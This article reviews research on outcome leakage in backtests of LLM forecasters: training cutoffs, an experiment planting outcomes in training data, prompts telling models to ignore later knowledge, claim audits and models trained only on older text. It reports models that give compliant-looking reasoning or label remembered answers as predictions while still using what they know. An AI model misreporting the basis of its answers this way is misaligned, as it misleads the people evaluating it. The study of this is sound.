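| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
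| Qwen3.8-27B | None found | March 2026 | August 2026 |

Li and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's dates are conservative, because the two GPT models kept an advantage for some time after those dates. The evidence is stronger for Astra than for Sol. When the researchers repeated the analysis on random resamples of the questions, 97% of the runs gave June for Astra, but only 33% did for Sol, whose dates mostly ranged from March to June. Even for Astra the excess is small, since a model that knew everything through April 30 and nothing afterwards would reach the low level in May.

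Astra's decline ended later on questions about the economy and policy, in July for both countries together and in August for the US alone. These questions most resemble the one about UK growth, and July 1 was the forecast date in the test by Wang and colleagues. This doesn't prove leakage, because economic figures often change slowly, and a model with recent background knowledge can sometimes pick the right option without having seen the number. The July and August dates were also at or near the latest the method allowed.

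A third approach measures the cutoff within the forecasting task. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, gave models only a date and asked them 20 times what the outcome had been, then found the last month for which they still tended to recall one. Of the seven models with both a measurable cutoff and an official one, five stopped recalling outcomes three to eight months before the official date, one stopped at that date, and one stopped a month after it.

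The approaches can give different cutoffs for the same model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Jia measured a cutoff of October 2024 and Li and colleagues measured February 2025, while Anthropic's training data runs to July 2025. Recalling an outcome from a date alone is harder than recognizing a fact among four options, so Jia's test stops detecting a model's knowledge at an earlier date.

All these methods find where a model's knowledge becomes sparse, but the model can still recall individual events from months in which its average score is low. The most memorable events are often the subjects of forecasting questions. A measured cutoff later than the stated one is a good reason to discard questions, but if the measured cutoff is earlier, the model may still have learned the outcomes of questions after it.

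### Safer dates leave fewer questions

A model's release date is the safest bound on its training data, because the model can't have trained on text written after its release. This holds as long as the developer doesn't change the weights or the system prompt afterwards. Anyone can check that if the weights are public, but if the model runs on the developer's servers, testers depend on the developer to label new versions.

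As a compromise, Paleka and colleagues also suggest adding a buffer of a few months to the stated cutoff. Three months would have been slightly too short for GPT-6 Astra, because the buffer would have ended on July 30, a week before OpenAI's last collection date. Claude Haiku 4.5 would have needed a buffer of five months.

Either choice reduces the number of usable questions, which must fall between the chosen date and the day of the test. That window is shrinking as stated cutoffs move closer to release dates. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o came out ten months after its stated cutoff, while GPT-6 Astra came out four months after its own. New models also arrive faster. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra after eight weeks, so a tester who accepted only questions from after Sol's release would have had eight weeks of questions by then. Having fewer questions makes the scores noisier,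 and the short window rules out long-range forecasts. Paleka and colleagues warn that backtesting could become impossible if developers start updating their models continuously.

### How partial memory improves a score

A faint memory of an outcome can improve a Brier score more than one might expect. Zhang and Stadie model leakage as a pull on the forecast. Let *h* be the honest forecast, meaning what the model would have said without leakage, and let *Y* be the outcome (1 or 0). Leakage moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way from *h* to *Y*:

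P = (1 − w)h + wY

The remaining error is P − Y = (1 − w)(h − Y). If b = (h − Y)² is the honest Brier score, the new score is (1 − w)²b, and the saving is

b − (1 − w)²b = b(2w − w²)

If the honest forecast is 30% and the event happens, the Brier score *b* is 0.49. With *w* = 0.5, the forecast moves halfway to the answer, to 65%, and the Brier score falls to 0.1225. That drop is three quarters of the drop that full knowledge of the outcome would produce. The table shows the same question with other values of *w*.

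| Pull toward the outcome (w) | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the maximum saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.49 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 0.397 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 0.240 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.1225 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Because the score squares each error, a forecast's first movements toward the outcome reduce the score's error term the most. In the earlier example, memorizing the outcomes of one question in twenty was enough to move a model past five leading competitors. If the model's forecasts moved only halfway toward the outcomes, one question in fifteen would have the same effect.

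The saving also depends on *b*, or how wrong the model would otherwise have been. If the honest forecast was 95% and the event happened, *b* is 0.0025, so even perfect memory saves almost nothing. Remembering the outcome in the 30% example saves as much as remembering 196 of these near-certainties. Inflation therefore depends much more on whether the memorized outcomes were surprising than on the percentage of questions the model has memorized.

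The formula assumes that leaked information never pulls a forecast away from the truth. That is reasonable when a model has memorized the outcome, but less so when it has seen only evidence about it. For example, a model trained on late polls before an election upset might do worse than one that wasn't.

### Planting outcomes in one of two twins

Nobody can directly observe a deployed model's honest forecast, so Zhang and Stadie created a case in which they could measure it. They continued training two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, on the same 95 million tokens (word fragments) of filler text from Wikipedia. They mixed in news-style documents about questions from ForecastBench. One copy's documents stated the outcomes, while the other copy got the same documents with the outcomes removed, so that it gained the same background knowledge without the answers.

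The experiment used 988 questions that resolved before April 2026. Zhang and Stadie had excluded questions the original model already answered correctly with high confidence. They randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 planted documents. One language model wrote the documents, and another checked that it could answer the question from the version that included the outcome but not from the version that omitted it.

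With no planted documents, the difference between the twins' Brier scores was −0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. One document improved the informed twin's score by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04 and 64 documents by 0.063. For comparison, the gap between superforecasters and the best model on ForecastBench in October 2025 was 0.020.

The twin trained on the outcome-free documents also beat the original model, by 0.036 on the topics those documents covered. Recency can produce this kind of gain, which is more than half the size of the largest effect from leakage. A tester who compared the informed twin with the original model would have attributed both gains to leakage.

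Inflation was largest on the hardest questions. Zhang and Stadie sorted the questions into five groups by how wrong the uninformed twin's forecasts were. With 64 documents per question, inflation rose from 0.010 in the easiest group to 0.128 in the hardest. The formula predicted the results fairly well but overestimated inflation in the hardest group, where the informed twin moved a smaller fraction of the way toward the outcome.

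However, this pattern depends on how "hard" is defined. Inflation is measured from the uninformed twin's error, so sorting by that error tends to put questions with large measured inflation in the hardest group. Zhang and Stadie therefore sorted the questions again by how uncertain the human crowd had been beforehand. With 64 documents, inflation was then 0.068 in each of the two easier groups and 0.053 in the hardest. They conclude that their result holds up, since the formula still fits the easier groups and overestimates the hardest. But inflation no longer increases with difficulty. The experiment supports the claim that leakage helps most where a model would otherwise have been wrong, but it does not support the claim that a tester could use the crowd's uncertainty to find those questions in advance.

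Because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", the informed twin also began to lean toward "no" on other questions. Its average probability of "yes" fell by almost 10 percentage points on later questions for which it had read no documents, which worsened its Brier score on them by 0.028. Anyone who simply compared scores before and after the cutoff would count this damage as further evidence of leakage.

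The experiment used only one base model and briefly continued its training with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added weights. The planted documents stated the outcomes plainly and made up a noticeable part of a small dataset. In real pretraining, a few articles about an event are scattered among trillions of tokens, so one document could have a very different effect.

Zhang and Stadie reanalyzed published results from Hubble, a set of models that another team pretrained from scratch. That team inserted benchmark questions and answers up to 256 times into the training data of some models, but not into that of otherwise identical models. In the largest models, which had 8 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens, one copy raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40 points.

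Hubble shows that a model can retain leaked answers through a full pretraining run, but it tested general knowledge and common sense rather than forecasting. It also inserted the test items directly into the training data, whereas leakage in a backtest usually comes from other text about the same events. Both experiments suggest that repetition matters a great deal. If so, the risk is greatest for elections, wars and other events that thousands of articles describe, especially those with surprising results.

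### Training a forecaster on resolved questions

A developer can also put outcomes into the weights deliberately, by training a model on questions that have already resolved. The model makes a forecast, and the training process adjusts its weights using a reward based on the outcome. The model may learn the outcomes of those questions as well as how to forecast better.

Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that trains on "Who will win the election?" and then on "Who will win the primaries?" The answer to the first question reveals the answer to the second. Shuffling questions at random, which is standard practice in machine learning, creates many such pairs. If the test set is drawn from the shuffled questions, the model may have learned related outcomes from later dates.

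The basic way to protect the test set is to split the data by date. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model trained in time order on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions. Every test question in the paper has a forecast date later than the last resolution date in the training set, so no training answer can come from the test period. A second experiment added 100,000 automatically generated questions and kept the combined set in time order.

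*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) used the last 128 questions of a training run for validation without separating them from the others by date. In a note added in October 2026, the author regrets this choice and now separates the two sets, but reports that it has not affected results in practice. The same note counts eight cases of genuine leakage, or 0.8%, in the summaries that models received with the questions. The unaffected results are mildly reassuring, but the effect probably depends on how closely the questions are related, since ten questions about the same election would leak far more than ten about unrelated companies.

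Sorting the training questions by date creates a different problem, as Paleka and colleagues explain. Suppose a question calls for a January forecast about an event in June. By the time the model reaches that question, it has already trained on outcomes from February to May. It is effectively forecasting from May, so it gets little practice at predicting further ahead.

One recent alternative is to train without outcomes. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) had a second language model grade how a forecaster searched, weighed evidence and revised its probabilities. The grader used only the information available at each stage, and penalized invented facts and leaked outcomes. Because the reward doesn't depend on what happened, the model can't learn the answers from it, and training doesn't have to wait for events to resolve.

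Chai and colleagues then tested their models on live questions. On 229 questions from ForecastBench, the original model had a Brier score of 0.198. Training it to imitate good research runs lowered the score to 0.192, and two versions of the graded training lowered it to 0.176 and 0.151.

It is less clear why the grading helped. Chai and colleagues had earlier analyzed 150 research runs by leading models and found that forecasts with reasoning errors were right about as often as those without. They take this as evidence that outcomes are a poor guide to reasoning quality. The result could also mean that the errors they looked for have little effect on accuracy.

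## Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The simplest way to deal with memorized outcomes is to ask the model not to use them. For a model trained through December 2026 to forecast as of July 1, the tester can write in the prompt that today is July 1 and that the model may use only information public by then. This *prompted cutoff* can be used with any model. If it were reliable, testers could again use any past event for backtests. Tests so far suggest that it changes what models write much more than what information their forecasts draw on.

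### Facts, word meanings and consequences

In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told models that their memory ended in a certain year and that they had never learned anything later, however obvious it seemed. They then asked three kinds of question. The success rates are averages over GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B.

| Kind of question | Example | Answer wanted | Success |
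|---|---|---|---|
| Direct facts | Who is US president? (cutoff 2022) | Joe Biden | 82.5% |
| Changed word meanings | What does "TikTok" mean? (cutoff about 2010) | The sound of a clock | 70.0% |
| Consequences of a later event | In what year are the Tokyo Olympics held? (cutoff 2018) | 2020 | 19.2% |

A definition counted as a success if the instruction moved it closer to the old meaning relative to the new one. An instruction that only changed the wording at random would succeed about half the time, so the 70% is less impressive than it looks.

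The Olympics question is hard because it doesn't mention the pandemic. A model has to detect that its answer, 2021, depends on something that happened after 2018. Forecasting questions often have this form. Another item in the set calls for a forecast, made from 2021, of how Nvidia's shares would perform in 2023. The expected answer is gradual growth, because the boom in generative AI had not begun.

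Models trained to reason at length did much better on these questions. OpenAI's o3 succeeded about half the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 70% of the time, compared with 13% to 20% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. But a model can succeed by working out what an earlier observer would have said, which doesn't require forgetting what happened later. A historian can likewise explain why many people in early 1914 expected peace, but it would make no sense to score the historian's own forecast for that year.

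### Making the model restate the rule

*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) improved on the basic instruction by adding a short step before the answer. In *self-recall*, the model writes one sentence stating its cutoff. In *question-recall*, it writes one sentence about relevant facts and the years they date from. Using both, in that order, generally worked best. The table shows how often models chose the right answer for the earlier date on the four-option questions about consequences.

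| Model | Instruction only | With step-by-step reasoning | With both recall steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39% | 33% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 25% | 66% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 61% | 70% |

The recall steps raised scores by 9 to 20 points, but the models still failed on 30% to 41% of the questions. Asking for ordinary step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's success rate. Asai and colleagues suspect that writing out its reasoning leads a model to bring up facts from after the cutoff.

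The baseline success rates matter more than the improvements on them. With the same instruction, GPT-4o changed its present-day answer on 14% of the consequence questions in the test by Gao and colleagues, and on 57% in the later test by Asai and colleagues. The later test offered four options instead of two and dropped questions that any of its models got wrong without a cutoff. If changes like these can move the result by 40 points, the success rate can't be read as the share of leakage that a prompt removes.

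They also built a new test from 900 events since the 13th century. A model was given a cutoff between zero and nine years before each event and had to say whether an event by that name had ever occurred. Llama's success rate rose from 72% to 90% with both recall steps. The correct answer is always "no", so the test measures obedience, and a model could get full marks by denying everything. That strategy would not work in forecasting, where the correct answer varies.

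### Nine models told to forget everything after 2022

Unlike these two studies, *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for probabilities, using about 470 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Some 200 had resolved before the earliest training cutoff of the nine models (April 2024), so all nine could have learned the outcomes. The other 276 had resolved after the latest cutoff (January 2025), so none could have. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, and ran each question three times. They reasoned that if the instruction worked, the models should do equally well on both groups.

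Without the instruction, the average Brier score was 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones. The instruction narrowed that gap by 48%, to about 0.07.

The instruction's effect varied a lot by topic. In business, it closed 91% of the gap, leaving 0.010. In politics and geopolitics, it closed only 33%, leaving 0.111. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of elections and wars is harder to suppress because so much of the training data covers them. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, also found that recall depends on the topic. When asked about past events from the prediction market Kalshi, models recalled entertainment outcomes most reliably and had much more trouble recalling details such as the highest temperature in Miami on a given day.

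Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference once the instruction was in place. GPT-4o checked each piece of written reasoning, known as a *trace*, for references to anything after January 1, 2023. It found none in 98.8% of traces from the three models trained to reason and 98.2% of those from the other six. Human reviewers agreed with 94% of its judgments on a sample of 36. The reasoning models still had larger gaps than the others, 0.086 against 0.064 when they answered directly and 0.097 against 0.067 when they wrote out their reasoning.

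Li and colleagues conclude that this kind of training teaches models to write compliant reasoning that still leads to the remembered answer. I find that explanation speculative, because the difference of 0.6 points in clean traces is tiny and the three reasoning models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) may remember more than the other group, which includes a 20-billion-parameter model. The more useful finding is that both groups wrote almost entirely clean traces and still did much better on the older questions.

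### Were the older questions easier?

The gap measures leakage only if the two groups of questions would otherwise have been equally hard. Li and colleagues checked this with the Metaculus crowd's forecasts from the first two weeks of each question. The crowd scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, a difference far too small to explain the models' gap.

But the crowd and the models had different tasks. People forecast each question from the day it opened, with that day's news. The models were supposed to forecast every question as if it were January 2023, which put the older questions at most 15 months ahead and the newer ones at least two years ahead. A model that followed the instruction perfectly should therefore do worse on the newer questions. It would also have less background for them, since text from 2022 contains a good deal about the disputes of 2023 but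 nothing about one that began in 2024. Some gap would remain even if the instruction worked, so the 52% left over can't all be counted as leakage.

Li and colleagues' main reply uses questions from the last quarter of 2024, which they say fall after GPT-5.1's training cutoff of September 2024 but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek did better on these questions, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204. It did worse on questions whose answers neither model could have known, scoring 0.23 to GPT-5.1's 0.21, so leakage is a plausible explanation for its lead on the 2024 questions.

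They go too far in calling the cutoff the only difference, though. Two models with similar averages can be good at different questions, and DeepSeek's later training would give it fresher background on late 2024 even if it had learned no outcomes. Its cutoff is also uncertain. The paper gives both December 2024 and January 2025, while Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, found no published date. When they tested models on US financial facts, the knowledge of both DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5, the predecessor of GPT-5.1, ran out in the third quarter of 2024. DeepSeek may still have learned about prominent later events, such as the November election, but it is not clear that its knowledge covered late 2024 while GPT-5.1's did not.

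Each model's scores over time are better evidence. GPT-5.1's Brier score worsened by about 0.13 around September 2024, and DeepSeek's by about 0.17 around January 2025. A general change in question difficulty would have affected both models at the same time, although before-and-after comparisons like this one also reflect recency.

Some answers almost certainly draw on knowledge of the outcome. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and explained that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified. Neither had done so by January 1, 2023. The instruction clearly fails in some cases, and probably in many, but this experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining gap is due to leakage.

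### The same question with and without a date

Qian and colleagues asked the same questions with and without the instruction, so they did not have to compare old questions with new ones. They collected 2,226 dated facts, such as monthly inflation rates and share prices, and offered several possible values for each. Every value appeared twice, once labeled as an outcome the model already knew and once as a prediction. In one version of the prompt, the model also had to assume that it was the last day of the previous month.

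| Model | Answers labeled as known, without → with the date | Accuracy, without → with the date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% → 1% | 76% → 75% |
| GPT-4o | 33% → 4% | 43% → 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% → 0% | 41% → 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% → 46% | 44% → 43% |

Telling the models to answer from an earlier date nearly eliminated claims to know the answer for three of the four models, but it changed no model's accuracy by more than a point. For example, GPT-5 was asked to predict Intel's closing price for January 2021 as if it were December 31, 2020. It chose $55.51, the correct value, and labeled it a prediction.

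The accuracy figures leave out numerical questions that a model could answer by repeating the previous month's value. Guessing would be right on about 27% of the remaining questions, but a model can beat that without having seen the outcomes. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) found that even models trained only on older text could predict later economic growth better than chance, using general associations with dates and eras. A fairer comparison is between GPT-5's own scores on earlier and later facts. Given the date, it got 83% right on facts from the period its training data covered and 39% on later ones.

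The instruction closed half the gap when Li and colleagues asked models for probabilities, but did nothing when Qian and colleagues made them pick a value. The difference in answer format is the likely reason. A model that would have said 99% can say 80% when told to act ignorant. If the event happened, its Brier score rises from 0.0001 to 0.04, which looks like partial forgetting even though the model still knows the answer. Hedging may therefore account for some of the 48%.

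Discarding questions whose outcomes a model reports knowing doesn't solve this, because strong models can understate their knowledge, as GPT-6 Astra did on financial news. When GPT-5 reported not knowing a fact from its known period, it still chose the right value 75% of the time, compared with 33% for facts from after that period.

The date in the instruction can also act as a cue. Jia gave 15 models a month's economic data and asked for market predictions, sometimes adding the date. In all six models of the 2026 generation, adding the date made predictions for months in known crises more pessimistic relative to those for calm years. When Jia gave the same data false dates, five and a half years off, the pessimism tended to follow the false date. The predictions apparently reflected what the models had learned about the stated period rather than the data provided.

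Unlike Jia's prompts, those in *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) forbade models to use later knowledge. The prompts gave models current interest rates, growth and inflation, and told them not to use any other knowledge from after a date several years earlier. Eliseev and Seleznev then replaced the current date with one well after the model's release and kept the figures the same. A model that followed the instruction should make the same forecasts both times, but none of the models they tested did.

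### Auditing the reasons a model gives

If a model can't ignore the outcomes it knows, a second system can check its work. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) proposes auditing the reasons a model writes for its forecast.

The audit first splits the explanation into single factual claims, which a language model sorts into nine categories. Claims in some categories need no further checking, because a definition can't leak the outcome and a statement of the outcome always does. For most other claims, the audit looks for the earliest date on which the public could have known the fact, searching the web if the model gives no date or an implausible one.

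One test question asked whether Elon Musk would be sanctioned for a tweet about buying out Tesla, with a forecast date of September 1, 2018. The forecasting model, Qwen3.5-35B, made seven claims. Three described real events from August. Three others concerned Musk's settlement with the US securities regulator, which the model dated to August instead of September 29. The last was that the settlement included a $20 million fine, which revealed the answer.

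A leaked claim matters more if the forecast depends on it, so Zhang and colleagues weight each claim by its *Shapley value*. Shapley values come from game theory, where they are used to divide a team's winnings among the players according to what each one adds. Here the players are claims, and the winnings are the improvement in the prediction over one made with no claims.

Suppose that an explanation contains two claims. The safe claim, A, is that the regulator had opened an investigation. The leaked claim, B, is that Musk had settled. In this invented example, a model shown only A improves its prediction by 10 points, a model shown only B by 40, and a model shown both by 42. What each claim adds depends on which comes first, so the method averages over both orders:

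| Order | Added by A (safe) | Added by B (leaked) |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 | 32 |
| B, then A | 2 | 40 |
| Shapley value (average) | 6 | 36 |

The leakage rate is the leaked share of the total weight, here 36 out of 42, or 86%. A simple count would have said 50%. In general, if φᵢ is the Shapley value of claim *i* and ℓᵢ is 1 for a leaked claim and 0 for a safe one,

leakage rate = Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

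The absolute values are there because a claim can also make a prediction worse. For the real Musk explanation, the rate was 46%. Ten claims have 1,024 subsets, so for longer explanations the audit shows the model only a sample of subsets and estimates the values from those.

The same checks can also repair a forecast. In the TimeSPEC system, a model searches the web with a date filter and drafts a forecast. A supervisor then removes the claims that fail the audit. If any fail, the model searches again and writes a new explanation, which the supervisor also checks. The final forecast comes from a prompt containing only the question and the claims that passed.

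### Leakage and accuracy with the audit

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,942 Autocast questions that had all resolved before the three models' training cutoffs. Each cell gives the leakage rate, then accuracy, calculated as 100 × (1 − Brier score).

| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date instruction only | 5.2% / 80.5 | 2.7% / 86.8 | 1.0% / 83.9 |
| With supervision, no search | 1.6% / 79.9 | 1.7% / 86.8 | 0.8% / 84.0 |
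| With search, no supervision | 13.1% / 85.4 | 8.9% / 87.8 | 4.7% / 84.2 |
| With both (TimeSPEC) | 1.8% / 83.9 | 1.0% / 87.4 | 0.8% / 83.9 |

Search raised accuracy but also leakage. Supervision then removed most of the leaked claims and lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.5 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that both search and supervision are necessary. The results support this most strongly for Qwen, the weakest of the three models. For Claude, accuracy varied by only 0.3 points across the four methods.

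They also ran 827 ForecastBench questions that resolved after all the cutoffs. Without search, the audit found leakage of 0.2% to 0.6%, so it rarely flags leakage that isn't there. With search but no supervision, the rate was 17% to 19%. Those leaks had to come from retrieved pages, since date filters let later text through. Supervision cut the rate to between 3% and 4%.

The effect on accuracy depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen rank groups of five stocks by their returns over the six months from December 1, 2019, a date when no one yet knew of the pandemic. Qwen scored 0.704 with only a date instruction and 0.613 with TimeSPEC. Random ranking would average 0.5. On US Supreme Court cases, where most of the relevant evidence predates the ruling, it scored 0.815 with only a date instruction and 0.818 with TimeSPEC.

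They interpret the lost accuracy as the part that came from leakage. But an audited forecast can also be worse than an honest one. Forecasting as of June 2019, a week before the basketball player Kevin Durant agreed to a contract worth about $41 million a year, TimeSPEC predicted $29.5 million. Zhang and colleagues call this error honest and say that the prediction was roughly the league's maximum salary for a veteran. In another run on the same question, a claim that passed the audit gave that maximum as about $39.9 million, so a forecaster with no inside knowledge could have come within 3% of the right answer.

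### Knowledge that stays out of the explanation

An audit of a model's written reasons can miss knowledge that the model used but didn't mention. In one of Eliseev and Seleznev's examples, Kimi K2 had to forecast the US central bank's interest rate for May 2006. The prompt set the current date to May 2005, when the rate was 3.0%, and banned knowledge from after May 2002 apart from the figures supplied. Kimi K2 reasoned from the rate rises of the 1990s and forecast 5.0%, which was the actual rate. An audit would find nothing to reject in this explanation, but it couldn't determine whether the forecast came from good reasoning, luck or memory.

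Sometimes a model's explanation and forecast don't match. Li and colleagues describe a question on whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 1, 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that past conflicts suggested a chance of roughly 10% to 20%, then gave 4%. It may have gone lower because it knew the outcome, but a careful forecaster who didn't know the outcome might also have given that war a lower chance than past conflicts suggested.

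TimeSPEC's last step limits the final prompt to approved claims, which is meant to exclude unstated knowledge. The model's weights don't change, though, and Zhang and colleagues accept that leaked information remains in the model. They describe that information as blocked rather than removed, but "blocked" seems too strong to me. A model that has memorized the outcome can still shift its forecast toward it when turning the approved claims into a number. It can also choose, from thousands of true and properly dated facts, the few that point to that outcome.

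One of the stock rankings shows how hard leakage is to detect. With only a date instruction, Qwen put five healthcare companies in the right order, and its explanation cited Covid-19 and Moderna's vaccine. TimeSPEC removed those references and brought the leakage rate to zero. Moderna still came first, but the explanation now cited its strong recovery during 2019. An analyst in December 2019 might have made the same choice for that reason, but a model might also have chosen Moderna because its training data covered the vaccine, and then justified the choice with earlier information.

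The main results are just as ambiguous. In the runs without search, supervision cut Qwen's leakage rate from 5.2% to 1.6%, while accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. The leaked claims may have contributed little to accuracy, or the model may have kept using what it knew without stating it.

One way to tell them apart would be to give the approved claims to forecasters who can't know the outcome, such as a model whose training ended before the forecast date. If they reached similar probabilities, the claims would be enough to justify the forecast. If only the original model did well, it was probably using something it hadn't written down, though a difference in general ability could produce the same result. Zhang and colleagues didn't run this test. They measured each claim's contribution with the same model that had written the explanation, so its memory could have affected those measurements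 too.

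## Models trained on older text and questions with names hidden

An audit can delete a leaked claim from a model's explanation, but the knowledge stays in the weights. One alternative is to train a model only on text from before the forecast date, so that its training data doesn't include the outcome. Another is to hide the names and dates in a question, so that the model can't identify the event. Much of this work comes from finance, where researchers test trading strategies on past data and call the problem *look-ahead bias*.

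### Training a model that stops in a given year

Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024) built an early series of this kind in *Time Machine GPT*, with one small model for each year from 2011 to 2022. The main difficulty was finding text with reliable dates. They used dated news articles and Wikipedia. Because the current version of a page about 2015 would have included later edits, they used Wikipedia's revision history to restore every page as it stood on December 31 of each year.

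They also tested training a finished model further on old text, which takes less compute. They trained their 2022 model on another billion tokens from earlier years and measured the probability it assigned to the names of 310 national leaders. When the added text came from two years before the leaders took office, the model still gave their names a higher probability than a model that had never been trained on text about them. Models retrained on pre-pandemic text also retained the term "COVID-19". The extra training shifted the model toward the past but did not erase what it had learned about later events.

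A series of models with successive cutoff dates therefore has to be trained on the oldest text first. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes two such series, ChronoGPT, which generates text, and ChronoBERT, which fills in missing words. Training for each started with 7 billion tokens from before 2000 and added 65 billion more in date order, with a copy of the model saved for each year from 1999 to 2024.

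*DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) and *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) then each introduced a larger series. The largest model in the second of these series, PIT-4B, has 4 billion parameters, which was also the largest size in a survey of yearly series in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026).

| Series | Yearly cutoffs | Parameters | Training text |
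|---|---|---|---|
| Time Machine GPT | 2011–2022 | 117 million | 2.5 billion tokens per model |
| ChronoGPT, first version | 1999–2024 | 124 million | 72 billion tokens in the full collection |
| DatedGPT | 2013–2024 | 1.3 billion | About 100 billion tokens per model |
| PIT-4B | 2013–2024 | 4 billion | 1 trillion tokens by the last model |

Yan and colleagues trained each model from scratch on the same amount of text, so a later model has newer knowledge but not more training text. Kelly and colleagues saved yearly copies during one continuous training run, as He and colleagues had done. That makes a larger model practical, but the 2024 copy was trained on far more text than the 2013 copy.

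### Later text that slips in

Both 2026 series use FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, or a subset of it. According to Yan and colleagues, its dates show when a crawler copied each page. A page copied in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but it can't contain anything written in 2016. Publication dates are less reliable for excluding later text, because a page published in 2015 and copied in 2020 may include five years of edits. Kelly and colleagues describe the FineWeb dates as publication dates. If Yan and colleagues are right, the PIT models are less likely to have seen later text than their paper implies.

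Scans of old books can contain text added later. *A Language Model from 1913* mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

The tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model processes, can also be newer than the model's training text. If it was built from 2021 text, "COVID" might have its own unit, which would hint that the word matters. PIT-4B's vocabulary has 50,304 units, a size commonly used with the tokenizer of GPT-2, a model from 2019. If Kelly and colleagues reused that tokenizer, their 2013 model has a slightly anachronistic vocabulary, though the effect on forecasts is probably tiny.

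Tuning a model to follow instructions is riskier, because the usual examples come from recent writers or recent models. Kelly and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 nano to remove examples containing facts that could go out of date. Yan and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to turn each year's documents into about 60,000 questions and answers. The model could use only words from the source document and common connecting words, and a script rejected answers that broke this rule. This method is stricter, but recent models still chose the documents and the facts to ask about.

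He and colleagues checked for leaks by asking ChronoBERT to fill in the name of the president inaugurated after each of several elections. No version correctly named a first-term president elected after its cutoff. This test would catch a large leak but might miss leaks of obscure facts. The 1999 version also answered "Roosevelt" for the 1992 election, which was before its cutoff, so its failure to name later presidents is weak evidence that its training data was clean.

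### How much weaker are these models?

Kelly and colleagues' results don't support their claim that removing later text lowers performance very little. Across seven tests of common sense and language understanding, PIT-4B averaged 58.1%, compared with 69.2% for Google's Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of similar size. Gemma-3-1B, with about a quarter as many parameters, averaged 58.5%. PIT-4B came close to the larger Gemma on everyday physical reasoning (78.9% against 80.0%) but was far behind on easy science questions (54.4% against 81.8%).

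They attribute most of the gap to scale, and the large improvement over ChronoGPT supports this. But Gemma-3-1B's score shows that a small parameter count can't explain the whole gap.

Forecasting world events also requires broad knowledge and the ability to follow instructions. The 2024 version of DatedGPT scored 23.7% on MMLU, a four-option test of academic subjects where guessing would score 25%. The four papers in the table test models on language skills or stock returns, and none tests the probabilities that models give for elections or wars.

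A clean backtest of PIT-4B would therefore be weak evidence of how well GPT-6 Astra forecasts. The two models differ in size, training text, tuning and reasoning ability, and any of these could explain a difference in their scores. Zhang and Stadie add that a reference model must have a cutoff before every question in the test, which can leave it too outdated to stand in for the model being tested. Models trained on older text are still useful as controls when they match the tested model more closely.

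### Does later text improve stock predictions?

Finance researchers have used these series to measure the value of look-ahead bias. They usually measure it with the *Sharpe ratio*, a portfolio's average return divided by how much its returns fluctuate.

He and colleagues had models convert news headlines into lists of numbers, then fitted a regression to predict the next day's returns from those numbers. Over 2008 to 2023, the portfolio based on ChronoBERT had a Sharpe ratio of 4.80, compared with 4.90 for Llama 3.1, a model more than 50 times larger whose training data ran past the end of the test period. They conclude that look-ahead bias is modest in this task.

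However, a model trained only on news from 1963 or earlier scored 3.42 in the same test, about 70% of Llama's ratio, even though it had no information about modern companies. Much of the performance must come from the regression, which was trained on actual returns, so the test is not very sensitive to what the language model learned in training.

Yan and colleagues asked models directly whether each of 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 was good, bad or neutral for a company's stock. They compared two methods for each model series. The clean method rated each year's headlines with a model trained through the previous year, and the other rated all the headlines with the 2024 model.

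| Series | Sharpe ratio, clean | Sharpe ratio, 2024 model throughout |
|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, tuned | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| PIT-4B | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| PIT-4B, tuned | 0.86 | 1.46 |
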